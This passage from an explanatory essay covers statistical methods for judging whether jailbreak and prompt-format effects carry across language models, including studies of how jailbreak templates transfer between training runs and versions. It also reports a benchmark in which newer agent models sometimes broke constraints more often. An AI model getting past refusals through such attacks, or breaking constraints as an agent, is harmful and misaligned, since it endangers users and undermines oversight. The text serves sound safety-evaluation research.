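An analyst makes the same mistake with models by assuming that those outside the panel would have behaved like those in it. Pooling all 1,200 attempts in each format puts the invented panel's gap about 5.9 standard errors from zero, which would occur by chance about five times in a billion.

That is a sound answer to whether JSON raises the average for these six models. To find out whether it raises the average for models in general, the analyst has to treat each model as one observation. That leaves only six observations, one format gap per model.

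1. The mean gap is 10.2 points and the standard deviation of the gaps is 24.5 points.
2. The standard error of the mean is 24.5 divided by the square root of six, or 10.0 points.
3. The mean is therefore about 1.0 standard errors from zero (t = 1.0), which gives p = 0.36 with five degrees of freedom.
4. The 95% interval runs from −15.5 to +35.8 points.

The panel is thus overwhelming evidence about its own average and almost no evidence about the average of other models.

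More attempts would not help. With 100 times as many attempts and the same success rates, z would rise to about 59 while t would stay at about 1.0. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows a related problem in studies that use a model as judge. Confidence intervals that ignore the choice of prompt and judge contain the true value less often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around a figure that depends on those choices. In the paper's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small.

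The t-test assumes that the gaps are roughly normally distributed, but five are near zero and one is 60. A sign-flip test doesn't need that assumption; it treats each gap as equally likely to have had the opposite sign. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, 32 give an average at least as far from zero as the real one, so p = 0.5 and the conclusion is the same as with the t-test.

### Random slopes

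Analysts often fit all the individual attempts in one regression instead of averaging them first. For attack text *i* on model *m*, with *J* equal to 1 for JSON and 0 for plain text, it could be

$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\beta_0+\beta_1J+u_m+v_mJ+w_i+z_iJ$$

Here $\beta_1$ is the average effect of JSON. The random intercept $u_m$ allows some models to be easier to attack than others in plain text, and the random slope $v_m$ allows JSON to affect some models more than others. The terms $w_i$ and $z_i$ are the corresponding random intercept and slope for attack texts. The regression estimates how much each of these four terms varies.

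Analysts can easily include a random intercept for each model but forget the random slope for format. The analysis then appears to treat models as a sample but still assumes that JSON affects them all equally. Because every model is tested in both formats, its intercept largely cancels out of the comparison, and the result is nearly as overconfident as if every trial were an independent observation.

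Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, gives a rule for studies that test an interaction and have repeated observations. The regression needs a slope for the combination of all the factors in that interaction that vary within a unit (here, a model). If a team asks whether JSON harms open-weight models more than commercial ones, each model is tested in both formats but belongs to only one group, so the regression needs a slope for format. If the team instead asks whether JSON does more harm with reasoning switched on, and tests every model in all four combinations, the regression needs a slope for the combination of format and reasoning.

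Some statisticians recommend treating models as fixed. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, does so when comparing six models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and three still did after correction for multiple tests. Messing also treats models as fixed, arguing that testers usually choose their judges deliberately and do not want to generalise to a population of models. Treating models as fixed is right for deciding which of six named models is best, but a claim that JSON makes language models easier to attack generalises to a population, so testing it requires the random slope.

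A stronger objection is that testers don't choose models at random. They choose models that are popular, cheap or easy to run, and a random slope can't correct for that. The interval is best read as describing models that the same testers might have chosen instead. Milička doubts that testing can establish claims about all language models, and suggests that reasoning about how the models work is a better approach. Evidence of a mechanism can extend a claim beyond the models tested, but researchers still have to check that the mechanism operates in other models.

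### Partial pooling

The spread between models can also improve the estimate for each one. An analyst could use each model's own gap, which is noisy, or give every model the pooled gap, which ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each gap towards the average, and moves imprecise gaps further. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) gives the formula for groups of people, and it works equally well for models:

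$$\hat g_m=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_m^2}\,(g_m-\mu)$$

The average gap is $\mu$, the standard deviation of the models' true gaps is $\tau$, and the standard error of model $m$'s measured gap is $\sigma_m$. In the invented panel, the six measured gaps have a variance of 598 and an average squared standard error of 16. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of about 583 for $\tau^2$, so $\tau$ is about 24 points.

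Pooling then changes very little. F's estimate moves from 60 to 58.7 points and A's from 2 to 2.1, because F's large gap is evidence that models can differ widely. In the altered panel, where F's gap was only ten points, $\tau^2$ is about 3 and F's estimate shrinks to about 3 points. Much of F's gap looks like chance next to five gaps near zero, although it was significant when tested alone. However, six models give only a rough estimate of $\tau$, so pooling could also be shrinking a real weakness in F.

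*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models to AI test results. It uses Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with a stated starting assumption called a prior. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model places overall performance midway between the two subjects' scores. The same structure can include a level for model families, so that ten models from one developer don't outweigh two from another.

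With few groups, the prior can strongly affect the result. The prior in this example favours a spread between subjects of about 0.1 or less in log-odds, but the two subjects differ by about 1.8. Data from thousands of questions can outweigh the prior when estimating each subject's own score. They help much less with the uncertainty of the overall score, because there are still only two subjects. An analyst with six models has the same problem and should report how the answer changes under other priors.

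Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's. This rule is unsafe because a model tested on only ten questions has an interval so wide that the intervals of many very different models would fit inside it. Any analysis, Bayesian or not, needs a margin to establish equivalence.

### Predicting the next model

An interval for the average gap does not say what to expect from a particular new model. That requires a prediction interval, which includes the spread between models as well as the uncertainty of the average. With *n* models, a mean gap $\bar g$ and a standard deviation *s*, it is

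$$\bar g\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n}$$

where *t* is 2.57 for six models and approaches 1.96 in large panels. The table applies this to the invented panel and to two real ones from earlier sections.

| Panel and comparison | Mean gap (points) | 95% interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six invented models, JSON against plain text | +10.2 | −15.5 to +35.8 | −58 to +78 |
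| 13 models, tool descriptions against tool outputs | −6.0 | −23.6 to +11.6 | −72 to +60 |
| Eight models, reply begun by the attacker against ordinary request | +53.3 | +28.6 to +77.9 | −21 to +127 |

Only the results for begun replies support a general claim about the average. Eight models were enough there because the effect was large and had the same sign in all of them. The results from the 13 models in the prompt-injection study don't settle even which location is riskier on average, and they give a buyer almost no idea which would be riskier for a new model.

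The prediction interval for begun replies includes zero, but it also extends above 100 points, the largest possible gap, so the normal approximation is too crude here. A simpler calculation assumes only that the next model comes from the same population as the first eight, which gives a one in nine chance that its gap would be smaller than all of theirs. The smallest gap was 8.5 points, for Claude 2.1, so a model that resists this attack would be unusual but not very surprising.

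### Shared data and ancestry

All these calculations assume that each model is a separate piece of evidence. Milička gives two reasons to doubt this. Developers train their models on much of the same text, such as Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and newer models learn partly from text that older models wrote. Developers also often build several models from one base model. If models built on the same base share a weakness, the cause may be the base model rather than the format.

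If the gaps of any two models in a panel have a correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth fewer independent models than it contains:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, 13 models are worth about 2.8 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

Shared training data does not weaken the evidence for a claim about models trained on ordinary web text, because that data is part of what defines the group. It is a serious problem if the claim covers models trained in some other way. A panel drawn heavily from one developer is a problem in both cases, and averaging the results within each developer first is a simple check.

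### GSM-Symbolic and its re-evaluation

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) made one of the best-known general claims from a panel of models when it argued that language models lack genuine logical reasoning. It used 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and created 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. It reported that accuracy fell consistently on the new versions across 25 models.

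Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of those models, all open-weight and none with more than 27 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a regression with a random intercept for each original question, because some questions are harder than others. They then refitted it 2,000 times on random resamples of whole questions. The resampling also accounts for questions whose new versions are unusually hard, which the intercept alone would miss. The standard calculation had flagged two more models as significant than the resampling did, one of them because of a faulty fit.

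Eight of the 20 models changed significantly. After correction for 20 tests, only phi-2's change remained significant, a fall from 60.0% to 39.7%. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the original claim about reasoning was premature.

They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions of numbers was 12 percentage points, although the original study had said that the range did not increase significantly. When they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. So even in the models that did worse, the new names and numbers were not just a surface change, because some of the questions needed harder arithmetic.

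To find out why the eight models did worse, Długosz and colleagues tried four other prompts. In one, they reworded the worked examples, and in another, the examples listed the known quantities before solving the problem. The other two asked for a Python program, which a computer then ran. The table shows the change in accuracy on the new versions, in points, for five of the models.

| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Quantities listed | Simple program | Program with quantities listed |
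|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | −20.3 | −8.0 | −17.0 | +3.6 | −2.2 |
| gemma-2b | −7.0 | −10.1 | +2.5 | −0.6 | −2.6 |
| gemma-2-9b | −7.9 | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | −6.9 | −4.3 | −0.3 | +3.9 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | −7.6 | −4.4 | −2.8 | +7.1 | +0.9 |

phi-2's large losses disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that calculation was its main difficulty. gemma-2b's loss disappeared when the prompt listed the quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to what. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. Llama-3-8B had a separate problem. Its accuracy on the original questions fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded prompt and to 16% with listed quantities, and many of its answers were empty.

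The paper presents these diagnoses as hypotheses, and the evidence is by far the strongest for phi-2. gemma-2-9b still lost 5.5 points with the reworded prompt, so its loss did not clearly depend on the original wording. That loss was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), but this may only be because there were few original questions. Still, a single cause would not easily explain why listing the quantities helped gemma-2b so much more than phi-2.

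### What the other twelve results leave open

The twelve models with non-significant results may still have been affected. Eleven of them did worse on the new versions, and the average change across all twelve was a drop of 2.7 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop of 7.1 points was non-significant, even though Mathstral's smaller drop of 6.9 points was significant.

Of the 20 models, 19 did worse, and the average loss across all 20 was 5.3 points. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.4 points for each model. If every model had a true loss of 5.3 points, only about seven of the 20 would reach significance on average. Eight did, so the count isn't evidence that the loss is confined to a minority.

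A joint analysis would estimate the average loss and the spread around it. Counting each model once gives a 95% interval of 3.1 to 7.5 points for the average loss. Without phi-2, the average is 4.5 points and the interval runs from 2.9 to 6.1. The panel contains nine models from Google, five from Mistral, four from Microsoft and two from Meta. Averaging each developer's models first gives a loss of 6.0 points, with an interval of 2.9 to 9.1. Neither phi-2 nor any one family accounts for the decline.

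But these intervals are calculated as if the questions were fixed, which is the fixed-effect fallacy. All the models answered the same 100 originals. If those were easier than a typical new version, perhaps because they contain smaller numbers, every model would lose accuracy together. In the worst case, the models' errors would be completely shared, and the average would be as uncertain as a single model's result. A loss of 5.3 points would then have a p-value of about 0.12. As a rough guide, the average loss remains significant if the correlation between the models' errors is below about 0.5.

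A regression with random slopes for both models and questions could estimate the real uncertainty from the individual answers. It would most likely show a modest loss in most of these models and a much larger one in phi-2. The loss would then be more general than "eight of 20" suggests, but it would still fall well short of showing that language models cannot reason, because larger numbers explain part of it and the panel contains no recent or very large models. Adding newer models would show whether the loss persists, but reducing the uncertainty about the questions would require more original questions.

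## What counts as one model

The calculations so far have treated each named model, such as GPT-4.1 or phi-2, as a single unit. But developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict text from a very large collection, and in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers repeat some or all of this work for a new version. A weakness can enter at any stage, so "model-specific" has at least five meanings.

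| The weakness is specific to | What produced it | A comparison that would show this |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Chance during pretraining | Another run on the same data, with the same safety training |
| A data recipe | The choice and filtering of the pretraining text | Several runs on each of several recipes |
| A round of safety training | The examples that teach refusal, or their order | Different safety training on the same pretrained model |
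| A version | Usually several changes at once | The same attacks on successive releases |
| A family | Data, design and methods that a developer reuses | Several versions from each of several developers |

Suppose the developer of an invented model, F, pretrains it again on the same data, and the 60-point gap between JSON and plain text disappears. Then the gap came from the original run, and changing the data would be wasted effort. If the gap remains after a new run but disappears with different safety examples, the developer should fix those examples. An outside tester has only the released F, which comes from one run, one recipe and one round of safety training. Running more attacks would measure the gap more precisely, but it wouldn't show which of the three caused it.

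### Training the same model again

To separate these levels, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used the 1-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, a public collection of small models from the research institute Ai2. These models cover 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs each. Runs on the same recipe differ in their random seed, a number that sets both the network's starting values and the order of the text. They gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models.

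Each model then generated 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. A judge model, WildGuard, classified each response as a refusal or non-refusal. This gives each model a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. The correlation between two models' lists measures how far the same prompts get past both models' refusals.

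### Correcting for sampling noise

Each rate comes from only 20 responses, so two models can look more different than they are. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 points. Even two identical models would therefore have a correlation below 1. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

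Here $r_{ab}$ is the measured correlation between models *a* and *b*. A model's reliability, $\rho$, is the expected correlation between its rates and a second set measured the same way. The calculation has four steps.

1. Split each model's responses to every prompt into odd- and even-numbered ones, and work out a rate for each half.
2. Find the correlation *h* between the two sets of rates.
3. Convert it to the reliability of all 20 responses, $\rho=2h/(1+h)$, because ten responses are noisier than 20. If *h* is 0.895, for example, the reliability is 0.945.
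4. Divide the measured correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together.

The reliabilities were all close to 0.945 for the recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely. The measured correlation was 0.930 between models from the same run and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing by 0.945 gives about 0.98 and 0.81.

Another test repeated the safety training of 12 models with the same settings, changing only how the processors shared the work. The two versions of each model should have been almost identical. The measured correlation between them averaged 0.945, and the corrected correlation was 0.9999, as expected if the correction formula works.

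The correction removes only the noise from sampling responses. Two models from one run often write nearly identical answers, and if the judge makes the same mistake on both, their correlation will still be too high.

### How much a new run changes

The table shows the corrected correlations over all 25 recipes, along with three simpler measures. The third column shows what share of the prompts that broke one model at least nine times in ten also broke the other model that often. The last two columns are about attack templates, fixed texts into which an attacker can insert different requests.

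| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompts that carry over | Best template stays best | A lead of 10 to 20 points reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% | 2.2% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | not reported | 26.6% |

A new run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and new data lowered it by a further 0.032. The run mattered more than the data in every recipe, although Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much. The rates were distinctive enough to identify a model's run. When they compared one model from each run with the other models from all 75 runs, the closest match always came from the same run. With only 50 random prompts, this was still true 98% of the time.

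Using the same seed does not reproduce a model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more, with identical starting values and the same text in the same order. Graphics processors do not repeat long calculations exactly, and in a short test the networks already differed after the first training step. The original and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 within a run. Sharing a seed may not make models even slightly more alike, because on harmless requests the same-seed runs had a lower correlation than runs with different seeds (0.819 compared with 0.851). A developer who kept the code, data and seed could therefore retrain the model and get a different set of weaknesses.

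Part of the difference between runs comes from a single internal signal. In each model, Chang and colleagues found the direction in its internal activity that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones, and measured how strongly each jailbreak prompt registered along it. They then edited one model so that every prompt registered as strongly as it did in a model from another run. This closed about half the gap between the correlation across the two models and the correlation within a single run. When they assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike. The experiment covered only one data recipe, but it suggests these runs refuse in similar ways and differ in which prompts trigger refusal.

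### What this means for a format gap

An attack template resembles an input format because it presents a request in a particular way. Of the 3,212 prompts, 1,212 combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 human-written templates. The most effective template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

Requiring the same one of 91 templates to be best on both models is a strict test. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so the second-best template can easily rank first by chance when the scores are close, and even models from the same run had different best templates a third of the time. If each model's best template were random, two models would share the same one only about 1% of the time, so 27% agreement still shows that the models have a lot in common.

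Comparing two templates is closer to measuring a format gap. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in about a quarter of models from another run on the same data. Leads above 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time. Within a single run, the reversal rates were 2.2% and 0.05%, so sampling noise explains very little of the reversal between runs. A tester who finds a 15-point gap between two formats in a single model may have measured that model well, but another run of the same training could easily have produced a gap in the other direction.

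The study did not compare JSON with plain text, so these percentages may not apply to them. Jailbreak templates differ in far more than layout. Each template also had its own set of requests, so one template's lead over another partly reflects which requests were easier.

To remove that problem, Chang and colleagues estimated each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty, then subtracted both, leaving the effect of pairing a particular template with a particular request. This pairing effect correlated at 0.946 within a run, 0.421 between runs on the same data and 0.365 between models with different data. The overall ranking of the templates was much more consistent between runs, with a corrected rank correlation of 0.741. The strong templates are therefore mostly the same from run to run, but which template suits which request varies much more. A format test that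 uses only a few requests is especially likely to give a result that does not carry over.

### What the models have in common

Even models with different pretraining data had a correlation of 0.779, although the paper's title could suggest that separate runs have unrelated weaknesses. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on a model from another run, and 92% as often when the data also differed. Only about 0.2% of prompts broke one model at least 90% of the time and a model from another run on the same data at most 10% of the time. An attack found on one of these models is a good first attack to try on the others.

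Some of that agreement may come from the safety training, which used the same examples for all 150 models. Chang and colleagues tested this by replacing the safety examples, about 13% of the data for the first stage of post-training, with the same number from other public sources. They predicted that the correlation between two models from the same run would stay above 0.811, but it was 0.558.

Changing the safety examples while keeping the same run therefore altered the pattern more than a new run did. The effect varied widely with the kind of prompt. The correlation fell to 0.390 on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection whose training examples were among those removed. It was 0.821 on the prompts built from human-written templates, still higher than the 0.773 for different runs with the original safety examples. So the claim that the run matters more than the data applies to pretraining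 data, and only when the safety training stays the same.

The pretraining data also mattered much more for how often a model broke than for which prompts broke it. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates, the run for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, but the 95% interval for the data's share is 12% to 70%. With a second judge model, the data accounted for only 23% and the run for 49%, so it is uncertain which of the two matters more.

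Comparing two data recipes using one model for each is unreliable. Such comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the average of all their models 23.4% of the time. One model's average rate estimated its recipe's rate with a standard error of 3.4 points, so the difference between two recipes had a standard error of about 4.9 points, and a difference of less than ten points could easily be chance. Repeating the safety training four times on one pretrained model lowers the standard error for a recipe only from 3.4 to 2.9 points, while using three pretraining runs lowers it to 2.0.

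### The judge and the size of the models

WildGuard misclassified many refusals as compliance. In an audit of 383 responses, it labelled about 55% as non-refusals, while two of the researchers labelled 30% that way. To find out whether these errors explained the main result, the same two researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them.

With the human labels, the correlation was 0.635 within a run and 0.479 between runs. Both figures are low partly because they are based on only three responses per prompt and are not corrected for noise. The difference of 0.156 has a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The judge's errors are therefore unlikely to have created the effect, but the size of the effect is much less certain than it appeared with the automatic judge.

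All the models come from one collection and were post-trained with the same method, and none has more than 1 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues predicted that the difference between the within-run and between-run correlations would shrink as models grew. The difference was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. When they counted only harmful answers instead of all non-refusals, the difference rose from 0.064 at the smallest size to 0.165 at the largest. These results show no clear trend to extend to commercial models, which are far larger.

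Direct evidence for larger models is missing. Chang and colleagues cite ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues that differed only in their starting values, but none of those models had learned to refuse. Each run took about 15,000 hours of processor time, which helps explain why few groups repeat the experiment at that size. Without that evidence, it is reasonable to expect some variation between large runs, but not to assume that a quarter of their format gaps would reverse.

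### Further training and new versions

Developers often continue training a model after testing it, and two models that look alike before an update can differ afterwards. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model into six branches. Each branch received a different final 500 million tokens of text, equal to about 1% of its training up to then. After identical instruction training, the branches scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

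Lu and colleagues then trained every branch on the same examples of preferred answers. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had ended on web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had ended on safety text. Tests run before this step would not have revealed this difference. The effect almost disappeared when the final stretch made up only a few hundredths of a percent of earlier training, so it may not matter for models already trained on trillions of tokens.

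Few studies follow models through several releases, as *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) describes an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The attack success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. The types of request that succeeded also changed. Cybercrime requests succeeded 83.3% of the time on Gemma 3 and 1.9% on Gemma 4, while misinformation requests still succeeded 52.8% of the time on Gemma 4.

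The search ran three times on each model, and all three results for Gemma 3 were higher than any for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With so few searches, the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. More searches would strengthen the evidence that Gemma 3 is weaker but would not show why. The models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images. An unlucky training run could also be the cause, since there is only one model from each generation.

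Mitra's search tailored attacks to each model and kept those that worked best. Attacks found on one generation produced harmful answers from another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. This looks like a much bigger difference than the one between training runs, but attacks selected this way might also transfer badly between two runs of the same version. Replaying them on a second run would show how much of the drop in success rate comes from the new version.

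Newer versions are not consistently safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of unsafe behaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including Grok (by 22.8 points) and GPT (by 14.9). But *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 jailbreak methods generally worked less often on newer Llama and GPT models. Both findings can hold because a model may get better at refusing harmful requests while becoming more likely to break rules as an agent.

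Comparing only the oldest and newest versions of a model can hide a temporary setback. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracks the gap between how often AI-written code works and how often it is also secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap was smaller in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between. The widening appeared when each model had 50 attempts at a task, but not when it had one.

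The same version name does not guarantee the same behaviour either, as Fan's repeat of the long JSON test on Claude Sonnet showed. A tester who reports a format gap in a commercial model should therefore give the test dates as well as the model's name, and test both formats in the same period.
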